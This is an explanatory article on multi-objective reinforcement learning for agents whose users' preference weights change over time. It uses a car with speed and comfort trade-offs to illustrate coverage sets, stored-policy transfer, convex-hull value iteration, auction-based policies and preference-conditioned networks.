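# Adapting reinforcement-learning agents to users whose preferences change over time

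## What changes when a user's priorities change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Usually a designer defines good behaviour with a single reward fixed before training starts, but a user's priorities can change. A commuter who normally wants a smooth ride may accept hard braking and sharp cornering when rushing to a hospital. A car that has learned only to drive smoothly cannot adapt well without retraining. Most research on this problem belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which gives each of the user's goals its own reward.

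### Agents, rewards and policies

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode, for instance one car trip:

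$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *value* of a policy is its expected return. With a single reward, each value is a single number, so the agent can rank any two policies and look for the policy with the highest value.

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from a standard one only in its reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines this reward as a vector with at least two entries, one for each objective. Returns and values then become vectors too, so policies no longer have a clear ranking. If one way of driving is faster and another is more comfortable, neither is better until somebody says how much comfort a gain in speed is worth.

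A *utility function* turns a vector of returns into one number for how satisfied the user is. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) separate the rewards, which come from the environment, from the utility that the user derives from them. A change of mind therefore need not ruin what the agent has learned. Each way of driving is still as fast and as jerky as before, and only the utility function changes. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, $u(\mathbf{G}) = w_1 G_1 + \dots + w_d G_d$, whose *preference weights* are non-negative and sum to one.

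Many designers combine all the objectives into one reward in advance. Hayes and colleagues object that the designer then tunes the reward by trial and error, sees only a few of the possible trade-offs, and in effect decides for the user. They add that a single-objective agent needs retraining or updating whenever the user's preferences change.

### A car with three ways of driving

Suppose a car has learned three policies. On every trip, their returns for speed and comfort are A = (9, 2), B = (6, 7) and C = (2, 9). The commuter's weights for speed and comfort are (0.3, 0.7) on an ordinary day and (0.9, 0.1) in an emergency.

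| Policy | Speed | Comfort | Utility on an ordinary day | Utility in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

On an ordinary day C is best, at 6.9. In the emergency A is best, at 8.3, and a car that continues with C gets only 2.7, a loss of 5.6 per trip. The agent's *regret* is the sum of such losses over time, measured against always following the best policy for the current preferences. If the car made three trips before switching to A, its regret would be 16.8.

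Not every change of weights changes which policy is best. Let $w$ be the weight on speed, so that comfort gets $1 - w$. The utilities are then $2 + 7w$ for A, $7 - w$ for B and $9 - 7w$ for C. C is best when $w$ is below 1/3, B is best between 1/3 and 5/8, and A is best above 5/8. A commuter whose speed weight drifts from 0.05 to 0.30 should see no difference, while a further step to 0.35 should triple the car's speed score, from 2 to 6. Less artificial tasks have such regions too. In Minecart, a simulated mining task from *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019), the default settings divide the possible weights into seven regions, each with its own best policy.

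*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) describes a single policy, trained in the CARLA driving simulator, that takes weights for speed, comfort, aggressiveness and efficiency as an input. The user cannot change the core reward for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying in lane. On one right turn, the car peaked at about 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 metres per second with all of it on comfort. Over 480 test episodes, average velocity rose with the speed weight and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) fell with the comfort weight, both at p < 0.001.

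The weights did affect how the agent drove, but it did not drive very well. The best configuration completed 57% of its routes on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its performance as robust. The measurements also compare separate episodes with different settings, and none covers a drive whose setting changes partway through.

### Which policies are worth keeping

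An agent that expects its user's priorities to change needs suitable policies ready, but it doesn't have to learn every policy. It can discard those that are Pareto-dominated. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the car also had a policy D = (5, 6), B would be better on both speed and comfort, so a user who likes both would never need D, however the balance between them shifts.

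The agent may not need all the remaining policies. A *coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function under consideration, so its size depends on which users the designer has in mind. If we add another policy, E = (4, 7.5), no other policy dominates it, since B is less comfortable and C is slower. But E is never the best choice for a user with a weighted-sum utility, because it beats B only when the speed weight is below 0.2 and beats C only when that weight is above about 0.43. For such users, A, B and C are a complete coverage set, known as a *convex coverage set*.

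E is useful to a different sort of user, one who insists on a comfort score of at least 7.5 and, once that is met, wants as much speed as possible. If this user's utility is the speed score when comfort reaches 7.5 and zero otherwise, A and B are worth nothing, C is worth 2 and E is worth 4. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, think such preferences are likely on a daily commute, where a passenger may want the ride to be comfortable before it gets faster. Their example of a sudden change is also a passenger, who learns of an emergency and gives up some comfort for speed.

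### Good on average, or good every time

With a threshold like that one, it matters whether the user cares about each trip or about the average over many. The literature has a criterion for each case:

$$\text{SER: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

*Scalarised expected returns* (SER) applies the utility function to the average return over many episodes, while *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) applies it to each episode's return and then averages the results.

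Suppose the car drives with policy B on three trips out of four and with C on the fourth, for an average return of (5, 7.5). For the commuter who insists on 7.5 for comfort, this mixture has a utility of 5 under SER, so it is better than E, which has a utility of 4. Under ESR, each B trip falls short on comfort and has a utility of 0, while each C trip has a utility of 2. The mixture's average utility is then only 0.5, so E is better, since its utility is still 4.

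For a weighted sum the disagreement cannot arise, because expectation is itself linear:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i G_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}]$$

At the ordinary weights (0.3, 0.7), the B-and-C mixture is worth 6.75 under both SER and ESR. For any nonlinear utility function, however, the two give different values for some distribution of returns.

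Whether SER or ESR is right depends more on the user's circumstances than on the mathematics. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can occasionally be late if early days make up for it, which suits SER. The other pays a fine for each late arrival and needs ESR. Deschamps and colleagues give a more extreme example, a vehicle that maximises speed for half the year and comfort for the other half. A user who wants a minimum level of each would find its yearly averages excellent but would not be satisfied on any single day.

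### What counts as a change of preference

Several different events can make a car's current policy the wrong one, and they call for different remedies.

A user may switch policies because the environment has changed rather than their preferences. Hayes and colleagues separate this from a change of preference, in which the decision process stays the same and only the preferences, which are external to it, change. Suppose roadworks cut policy A from (9, 2) to (5, 2) and leave B and C unchanged. At the emergency weights, A is now worth 4.7 and B 6.1, so a user in just as much of a hurry as before should switch to B. An agent that saw this user ask for B, but had not noticed the roadworks, might conclude that the user was no longer in a hurry.

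A change in fuel prices is a borderline case because it can change the preference weights without changing the user's tastes. Abels and colleagues use this example to introduce the *dynamic weights setting*, in which the weights change while the agent is learning or acting. If fuel becomes more expensive, a shorter journey may no longer justify the extra consumption. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise suggests handling price changes by re-weighting the fuel-cost term in proportion. This works if the reward measures fuel in litres, because the price then affects only the weight on each litre. If the reward measures fuel in money, a price change alters the reward function itself, and the agent's stored values for fuel are out of date.

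Alternatively, the preference may have stayed the same while the agent learned more about it. Suppose the agent has been assuming weights of (0.3, 0.7), but the commuter's have always been (0.4, 0.6), so B was the right policy from the start. Correcting this mistake looks the same to an observer as responding to a change, but the agent should treat old evidence differently in the two cases. If the preference is constant, the agent should pool data from every past trip. If it changed last Tuesday, earlier trips are misleading, and including them slows the agent's adjustment.

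A fixed preference that depends on context is the hardest case to distinguish from a real change in preferences. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe a car whose objectives are a short journey, pedestrian safety and few uneven surfaces. They rank these lexicographically, so a lower objective matters only after the higher ones have been satisfied. Travel time comes first on a highway, pedestrian safety on busy urban streets, and avoiding uneven surfaces in a construction zone. The car reorders its objectives every time it enters a new zone, but the rule that links zones to orderings never changes.

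The hospital trip fits either description. If the state includes an "emergency" feature, the commuter has one constant preference with two branches; without that feature, the weights have jumped. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) formalises a similar idea by combining the ordinary state and the preferences into an enlarged state, with static preferences as a limiting case. The choice of description therefore depends mostly on what the designer foresaw and what the car can sense, rather than on the commuter. A contextual rule covers an emergency that is represented in the state. If the passenger learns of the emergency by phone and the car has no access to the call, the agent's only evidence is the passenger's changed behaviour.

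*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of this kind, where the weights are hidden and drift with influences the model leaves out, such as urgency, risk or a shortage of energy. The weights don't affect how the environment responds to actions, so in that respect only the preferences change. But the weights are the agent's own priorities. In one task, an agent queuing for food has to balance fairness against its energy. There is no user whose wishes it might get wrong, as there is with the commuter, so success at this task is weaker evidence about serving a person than it may seem.

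### Two scenarios with a moving user

Hayes and colleagues list six situations that call for a multi-objective approach. Four of them do not depend on the user changing their mind. In the *unknown utility function* scenario, the utility function becomes known only after the agent has learned its policies. In *decision support*, the utility function stays implicit, and the user picks from a set of policies. In the *known utility function* scenario, it is known from the start, but collapsing the objectives into one reward could make the problem intractable. In *interactive decision support*, the agent questions the user while it learns.

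The *dynamic utility function* scenario is closest to the hospital trip. The user's preferences change over time, and the agent should have a finite set of policies that it can choose from and keep improving. The paper's example is military purchasing, where a new government brings new priorities but equipment can take ten years to build. The paper acknowledges that an agent could instead keep one policy and adapt it after each change, but argues that a ready-made set spares the user a period of poor behaviour while the agent catches up. In the purchasing example, switching policies also means cancelled orders and retraining, whereas a car can switch with almost no disruption.

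Preparing in advance also takes time, which may not be available. Abels and colleagues point out that there is often no chance to learn a whole coverage set beforehand, and that an agent judged by its regret wastes effort by training for weights no user has yet. Deschamps and colleagues, who study continual learning with non-linear utilities, rule out a preparatory phase altogether. The disagreement is mostly about deployment. The case for a ready-made set looks strong for a car maker that can prepare for years in a good simulator, but an agent that has to learn after deployment doesn't have that time.

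In the *review and adjust* scenario, the agent learns a coverage set, the user selects a policy, and the user can then review and revise that choice before the policy is executed. The review can also reveal that the objectives were wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic with pollution as a single objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers split the objective in two, one for the city overall and one for sensitive places. Changing the weights could not have fixed the problem, because the old reward vector had no separate entry for pollution near the school.

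Objectives can also come and go while an agent is running. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give each objective its own policy. At each step the policies bid for the right to act, with higher bids in more urgent states. When an objective appears or disappears, the system adds or removes one policy. Shabadi and Mallik report substantially better results than single policies trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on two Atari games and a path-planning task. The objectives must all be of one type, such as reaching a target. Hayes and colleagues had earlier criticised methods that treat objectives as competing agents and reach a compromise through votes or equilibria, because nothing guarantees that the compromise is the one the user wants. The auction seems open to the same criticism when the user cares little about the most urgent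 objective.

### Noticing, inferring, acting

An agent that serves a user with changing preferences must notice that the old preferences no longer hold, infer the new ones, and act on them. Much of the literature addresses only the last step. The agents of Abels and colleagues and the car of Surmann and colleagues receive each new weight vector as an input, and *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) also expresses the changing preferences as numeric weights. This is reasonable if the user can set the weights with a slider, but it leaves out most of the difficulty if the user can't, for example because they are on the phone to a hospital.

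Inferring preferences matters because people often cannot state them as numerical weights. In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) note that a decision-maker's preferences are not always available, but their behaviour often is. They use the term "preference inference" for working out the preferences from the behaviour. Cao and colleagues similarly separate judging what matters now from choosing an action based on that judgement. Their agent keeps re-estimating the weights from a short window of recent history, so it detects a change and infers the new weights in the same step.

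In the car example, mistakes at each stage lead to different losses. If the agent infers an emergency speed weight of 0.7 when the true weight is 0.9, it still picks policy A and loses nothing. If it infers 0.6, it picks B and loses 2.2. If it misses the change altogether, it loses 5.6. If it wrongly detects an emergency on an ordinary day and drives fast under policy A, it loses 2.8.

The agent also does not need to be sure there is an emergency before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to an emergency. Because utility is linear in the weights, the best policy under uncertainty is the best one for the average weights, and the average speed weight is $0.3 + 0.6p$. The car should switch from C to B when $p$ exceeds 1/18, or about 6%, and from B to A when $p$ exceeds 13/24, or about 54%. At $p = 0.3$, B has an expected utility of 6.52, compared with 5.64 for C and 5.36 for A, even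 though B is not the best policy on an ordinary day or in an emergency.

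## Storing several policies and switching between them

Suppose the commuter tells the car that the weights are now (0.9, 0.1). The car then only needs a policy that suits the new weights, because it doesn't have to detect the change or infer the weights itself. It can find one quickly if it has kept the policies it learned for earlier weights. This is a form of *prior-guided adaptation*, which means using earlier knowledge, such as stored policies or a probability distribution over likely preferences, to adjust to new preferences.

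### Starting from the best stored policy

Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed the basic method in 2005. Their agent stores a finite number of policies, chooses a suitable one for any new weights and then improves it. A follow-up from the same group, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the steps:

1. The agent learns a policy for the first weights and stores it with its value vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi$, which has one entry for each objective.
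2. When the weights change to $\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}$, the agent computes the weighted value of every policy in its store Π and starts from the best one:
$$\pi_{\text{init}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$
3. It continues learning from there under the new weights.
4. Once learning has converged, it stores the new policy only if the improvement exceeds a threshold δ:
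$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\text{new}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\text{init}} > \delta$$

The second step works only because the agent stores values as vectors. Policy C's vector, (2, 9), gives the right value for any weights, whereas the single number 6.9 would be useless once the weights changed. The agent also keeps a vector for each state, so it can resume learning from a stored policy as well as execute it. Mehta and colleagues measure value as average reward per unit of time instead of discounted return. Both measures are linear in the weights, so the steps are the same.

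Suppose the car has stored policies B and C when the emergency comes. At the new weights B is worth 6.1 and C is worth 2.7, so the car switches to B at once and learns from there until it reaches A, which is worth 8.3. If that takes ten trips, and the car drives as B does until then, its regret is 22. A car that had stored only C would have a regret of 56 over the same ten trips. A beats B by 2.2 at these weights, so with any threshold below 2.2 the car stores A and can switch to it at once in the next emergency.

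The threshold keeps the store small, but which policies it excludes depends on the order in which the weights arrive. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the car has stored only A and C. If the speed weight moves to 0.4, the car starts from C (worth 6.2), learns B (worth 6.6) and discards it, because the improvement is only 0.4. If the weight then moves to 0.5, A and C are both worth 5.5 and B is worth 6.5, so the car has to learn B again. If the weight had gone straight to 0.5, the car would have stored B the first time.

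### Why a few policies can cover every preference

There are infinitely many possible weights, so it may seem odd that a short list of policies could be enough. The reason is that a policy's utility is a linear function of the weights. For the car, the best achievable utility at speed weight $w$ is

$$V^*(w) = \max\,(9 - 7w,\;\; 7 - w,\;\; 2 + 7w),$$

whose graph consists of three straight pieces, one for each policy. With more objectives the lines become planes, but the maximum is still convex and piecewise linear.

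The weights for which a policy is best therefore form a single interval. If B is at least as good as A at two weights, it is also at least as good at every weight between them, because a linear function that is non-negative at both ends of an interval is non-negative throughout. An agent that finds the same policy best at 0.4 and at 0.6 can skip the weights in between.

A user who tolerates small losses needs even fewer policies. If the car stored only A and C, the most it could lose by not having B would be 1.0 per trip, when the speed weight is 0.5.

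Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, compared competing criteria by a single fixed ordering, which rules out a change of priorities. Natarajan and Tadepalli later showed that a small number of policies can cover the weights well in two domains, network routing and a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally attractive piles of food. Vaishnav, Donta and Magnusson (2025), in *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning*, give the example of a sensor network that should save battery power during routine monitoring but deliver an emergency alert as reliably as possible. Before preferences change, their algorithm learns several tables of action values in parallel, one for each of a set of preferences. It interpolates between them when a new preference falls outside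 the set.

### When a stored policy is a bad starting point

A policy that performs well at the new weights isn't necessarily a good one to learn from. Mehta and colleagues tested this in a simplified strategy game, in which a peasant on a grid gathers wood and gold and fights off enemies. They trained an agent on zero to ten random sets of weights, then measured how quickly it learned for a test set in which every weight was 0.5. They averaged the results over ten repetitions with different training weights.

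With only one stored policy, the agent learned the test task more slowly than it did with none. This is negative forward transfer, in which learning for one preference hurts performance on a later one. Mehta and colleagues attributed it to the agent always reusing its past experience, even when that experience was limited. The agent improved as it saw more training weights. But it did slightly better when they repeated the experiment without any stored policies, so that it carried over only its model of how the game responds to actions. In this test, most of the benefit of experience therefore came from the model rather than the stored policies.

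A second agent divided the game into subtasks, such as walking to a place, harvesting and attacking, and stored values for each subtask separately. It learned the test task very quickly after training on a single set of weights, and the stored policies did help this agent. This is probably because the best way to walk to a gold mine is the same whatever gold is worth, so the agent can reuse that part unchanged. A car's lane-keeping should likewise carry over from a comfortable drive to a fast one. In the later journal version, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) report significant transfer for both kinds of agent, and the one that uses subtasks benefits more.

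However, a car that learns more slowly can still serve its passenger better, because regret also depends on how well the car drives while it learns. Suppose a car that starts from B needs 30 trips to reach A and drives as B does until then, for a regret of 66. A car that starts from scratch might need only 15 trips, but if its average utility over them is 3, its regret is 79.5.

### Learning every policy beforehand

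An agent can avoid learning after a user's preferences change if it already has a best policy for every possible set of weights. In *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, Barrett and Narayanan (2008) showed how to compute all these policies in one run.

They illustrate the aim with a guinea pig that can reach one of four stashes of food in a maze. The stashes' rewards for hay and carrot are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). An animal whose weight on hay is above 0.6 should go to the first stash, one whose weight on carrot is above 0.6 to the second, and all others to the third. No animal should choose the fourth, even though no other stash has a higher reward for both foods. The fourth stash is like the car's policy E.

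Their algorithm modifies value iteration, a standard method for computing the best policy when the agent knows the transition probabilities. Value iteration works backwards. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The agent repeats this update for every state and action until the values stop changing. With several objectives and unknown weights, there is no single best next action, so Barrett and Narayanan pass back a set of value vectors:

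$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \text{hull} \bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\,\Big]$$

The union collects the vectors of all the next actions. The "hull" operation keeps only the corners of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. These corners are exactly the vectors that are best for at least one choice of weights.

Suppose that A, B, C and E are ways for the car to continue from a junction. The hull operation removes E. If the drive to the junction has a reward of (1, 1) and the discount factor is 0.9, the algorithm passes back the vectors (9.1, 2.8) for A, (6.4, 7.3) for B and (2.8, 9.1) for C. Chance events require more computation. If a traffic light can be red or green and the car can follow any of the three policies in each case, there are nine combined plans, such as "A if red, B if green". The algorithm computes the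 average vector of each plan and discards those that are not best under any weights.

To prove that this works, Barrett and Narayanan fix an arbitrary weight vector and take the best value for it from each set. Because the agent can choose separately in each possible next state, the maximum of the sum over next states equals the sum of the maxima, and the update reduces to ordinary value iteration for that weight vector. The method therefore finds the right answer for every linear preference, and needs no more rounds of updates than ordinary value iteration would for that preference.

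In a test of this approach, an agent carries two kinds of resource home across a grid with two enemy squares. Each visit to an enemy square has a 10% chance of an attack, which sends the agent home with nothing. Six policies cover all non-negative weights on the two resources and on avoiding attacks. They range from collecting both resources by walking through both enemy squares to fetching a single resource while avoiding every enemy. If the user becomes more worried about attacks, the agent looks up the policy for the new weights and needs no further learning.

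Each round of updates takes much more computation, though. If each set contains $n$ vectors and there are $d$ objectives, the work grows by a factor of up to $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$. With ten vectors, that is up to 10,000 for four objectives and up to a million for six. The number of vectors can also be very large, because in the worst case every policy is best for some weights, and a task with only 20 states and four actions has $4^{20}$ policies, about a trillion. Barrett and Narayanan expect the extra computation to be tolerable with five or fewer objectives. They also suggest ruling out weights that no user will have. Excluding negative weights alone should reduce the work of computing the hulls by a factor of about $2^d$.

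### Before the change or after it

An agent that learns on demand incurs regret only the first time it needs each policy. After the car's first emergency, which adds a regret of 22, policy A is stored, and the commuter can alternate between ordinary days and emergencies a hundred times without further loss. Total regret therefore depends on how many policies the user's weights require, not on how often the weights change. For a user who moves back and forth between a few priorities, learning everything in advance avoids only a handful of bad periods.

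But the first time can matter most. Emergencies are rare, so the car is unlikely to have learned a policy for one before, and learning on demand means experimenting with a faster driving style while the passenger is trying to get to a hospital. Learning policies in advance seems clearly better here, if the car maker has the resources. Even a store that contained only A and C would limit the loss to 1.0 per trip at any weights.

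Preparation also depends on an accurate model of the environment. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm needs the transition probabilities, although they note that the same idea works with methods that learn from experience, if those methods can learn about one policy while following another. Stored values can also go out of date. After the roadworks that slowed policy A, a car that relied on its old vectors would still choose A in an emergency. An agent will discover this mistake only if it keeps learning after it switches. For the commuter, it is probably best to compute the coverage set in a simulator and then update it from experience on the road.

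In their original form, both approaches also store separate values for every state, which is impossible if the state is a camera image. Abels and colleagues criticize the 2005 method for this and instead propose a neural network that takes the weights as an input.

### When objectives appear and disappear

Stored value vectors cover a fixed list of objectives. If the user acquires a new goal, the vectors have no entry for it, and perhaps no stored policy pursues it. The auction method of Shabadi and Mallik avoids this problem because each of its policies serves a single objective.

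The main example is a robot that delivers food to cats in a shelter. Each request for food is an objective, and it vanishes if the robot takes too long. At regular intervals, every policy proposes an action and submits a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction, and the system breaks ties at random. All requests are of the same type, so one trained policy can serve any of them, and the system starts another copy of it for each new request. Each copy receives its own target and a summary of all active targets. A component called attention pooling compresses that summary to a fixed size, however many targets there are.

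Without some cost to bidding, each policy would learn to bid the maximum every time. Shabadi and Mallik therefore subtract a penalty from a policy's reward in proportion to its bid. In the *Winner-Pays* version only the winner incurs the penalty, and in the *All-Pay* version every policy does. How much a policy should bid depends on its *control gain*:

$$G_i = V_i^{\text{win}} - V_i^{\text{lose}}$$

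The gain is the difference between policy $i$'s expected return if it controls the robot for the next interval and its lowest expected return if another policy does. The gain is large for a cat that is about to leave, but small if the robot is heading towards that cat anyway to feed its neighbour.

Suppose three policies have control gains of 8, 3 and 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of bid. Under Winner-Pays, the second policy ends up worse off if it wins with a bid above 3, while the first can win with a bid of 4 and still net 4. Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy with the largest gain wins in any pure Nash equilibrium, where each policy makes a definite bid and none could do better by changing only its own. The proof requires that the largest gain exceed the next by more than the penalty on one unit, and that the penalty on the maximum bid exceed every gain. Under All-Pay, the equilibrium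 involves random bids, and the policy with the largest gain wins with probability $1 - G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the largest and second-largest gains, or about 81% of the time in this example.

The second condition looks hard to reconcile with the experiments. In the cat-feeding task, the maximum bid was 6 and the penalty was 0.1 per unit, so the penalty for a bid never exceeded 0.6, while the reward was 50 for feeding a cat and −50 for losing one. Bidding 6 could be worthwhile for two policies with very different gains, and the choice between them would then be random. The method's measured performance therefore supports it more strongly than the theorem does.

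Shabadi and Mallik compared the auctions with a single policy trained by PPO on the total reward and with deep W-learning. Deep W-learning is an earlier method that also has one policy per objective, but it trains separate networks to estimate how urgent each objective is. The score for cat feeding is the number of requests served minus the number that expired. In the two Atari games, Assault and Air-raid, each enemy ship is an objective, and the score is the game's built-in score. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

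| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single PPO policy (best version) | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The cat-feeding result is the most convincing. The single policy had as much training experience as the auction policies, and Shabadi and Mallik tuned its settings over 40 trials and tried two kinds of extra reward to guide it, but it still let more requests expire than it served. Its lack of attention pooling doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the Winner-Pays auction also scored 51.7 without pooling. The auction policies, trained with eight cats, still performed well with up to 14. Removing the bid penalty made all the policies overbid and lowered the score, so the penalty matters in practice even if the theorem doesn't apply.

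The Atari results are less informative about bidding. In Assault most bids were zero, which Shabadi and Mallik take to mean that random assignment of control is good enough when targets don't expire. The advantage in that game must come mostly from giving each ship its own policy, which makes it easier for the agent to learn which action earned which reward. In Air-raid the better auction scored only 10% more than the single policy, whose scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 1,170), so ten runs are too few to establish a difference.

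None of these tests involves a user who changes their mind about what matters. The set of targets changes, but every target counts equally throughout, and the measure of success is the unweighted sum of the rewards. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the auction can reduce that sum, for example by sending the robot to one urgent cat in a far corner when a larger group is waiting in the opposite corner. A user who prefers the larger group cannot tell the robot so. Multiplying each policy's reward by a preference weight would be a natural extension, since it would also scale the control gains, but the policies would probably have to learn to bid again.

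The method could suit the part of the hospital trip that has a deadline. "Reach the hospital by three o'clock" is a new target, and its policy should bid more as the spare time runs out. But the method requires all objectives to be of the same type, and comfort matters throughout the drive rather than being completed at some point. The auction could therefore add the hospital to a list of errands, but it could not decide how much harder the car should brake on the way there.

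## One policy that takes the priorities as input

A car that learns policies A, B and C separately may have to learn shared skills, such as stopping at red lights, three times. A *preference-conditioned policy* is a single policy that takes the current preference weights as input. When the commuter's weights change from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.1), the car feeds the new weights into the same neural network, and its driving changes at the next step. The car has no store of policies to search, and if the network has learned well, it needs no further training.

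### The conditioned network

In 2019 Abels and colleagues built such a policy, the *conditioned network*, using deep Q-learning. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates, for each state and action, the return the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The conditioned network takes the weights $\mathbf{w}$ as input along with the state, and outputs for each action a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w})$ with one estimate per objective. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w})$, and sometimes a random one to explore.

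Training one ordinary network per objective and adding up their estimates using the weights fails whenever the objectives require different actions later on. Suppose a motorway leads to a junction where the car must take either a fast road, with a return of (9, 0) for speed and comfort, or a scenic one, with a return of (0, 9). A back road gives (6, 7). The speed network and the comfort network both estimate 9 for the motorway, but their estimates are based on different turns at the junction. At equal weights, the motorway therefore appears worth 9 and the back road 6.5, but the car can take only one turn and ends up with 4.5. When Abels and colleagues tried this method, its regret was more than twice that of a network with no weight input.

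The conditioned network avoids the problem because all the entries of its output vector describe the same future behaviour. To train it, the agent stores each step as a *transition*, which consists of the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the next state $s'$. For any weights, a transition gives a target for the network's estimate:

$$\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}^-(s', a^*;\mathbf{w}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w})$$

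Here $\mathbf{Q}^-$ is a copy of the network that the agent updates only at intervals, which keeps the targets steady. The loss compares the network's output with two such targets:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,\big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_t} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}_t)\big| + \big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_j} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}_j)\big|\,\Big]$$

The first term uses the current weights $\mathbf{w}_t$, and the second uses weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ that the agent draws at random from those it has encountered.

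One transition can be used in both terms because the reward vector doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the car accelerates hard, receives the reward (1, 0), and reaches a point where it can continue with A, B or C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is (9.1, 1.8) at the emergency weights, where A is the best continuation, and (2.8, 8.1) at the ordinary weights, where C is the best.

The second term limits forgetting. The network uses the same parameters for every set of weights, so an adjustment that improves its estimates for the emergency can worsen those for an ordinary day. If the agent trained only on the current weights during a long emergency, these errors could build up uncorrected, and the car might have lost its comfortable driving style by the time the commuter wanted it back. This would be negative backward transfer, in which learning for one preference hurts performance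 on an earlier one. The second term keeps correcting the estimates for earlier weights, but this uses half of each update on preferences the user doesn't currently have.

### Why old experience can mislead

Deep Q-learning trains on transitions drawn from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. After months of gentle driving, the car's buffer contains almost only gentle driving. When the weights change to (0.9, 0.1), the car can use this data to work out how little gentle driving is now worth, but it has almost no evidence about what happens when it accelerates hard. Its estimates for fast driving are guesses, and training on the old data doesn't correct them. Abels and colleagues observe that a policy trained only on another policy's experience typically moves away from the best policy for its own weights.

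A larger buffer would help only temporarily, because the agent would eventually overwrite its early, varied experience. Even before then, the useful transitions might be a tiny fraction of what it samples. Restarting exploration after every change in preferences would supply fresh data, but the user would have to sit through it.

*Diverse Experience Replay* splits the buffer into an ordinary half and a diverse half. New experience goes into the ordinary half, which discards its oldest contents. When an episode's trajectory (its whole sequence of transitions) leaves the ordinary half, the agent considers it for the diverse half. The agent compares trajectories there by the *crowding distance* of their return vectors, which measures how far a vector is from its neighbours. If the diverse half holds ten trajectories with returns near (2, 9) and one near (9, 2), the agent discards one of those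 ten to make room for a new trajectory. The agent samples from both halves without distinction.

The buffer keeps or discards a trajectory as a unit because Q-learning passes information backwards, one transition at a time. If a car earns its reward only on arrival, and the buffer lacks a transition from the middle of the trip, the reward can't affect the estimated value of setting out. Two earlier methods that select transitions individually did worse than Diverse Experience Replay in the same test. The conditioned network's average regret was 0.41 and 0.24 with those methods, 0.18 with Diverse Experience Replay, and 0.25 with an ordinary buffer. But the earlier methods also use different selection rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping trajectories whole.

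### Minecart

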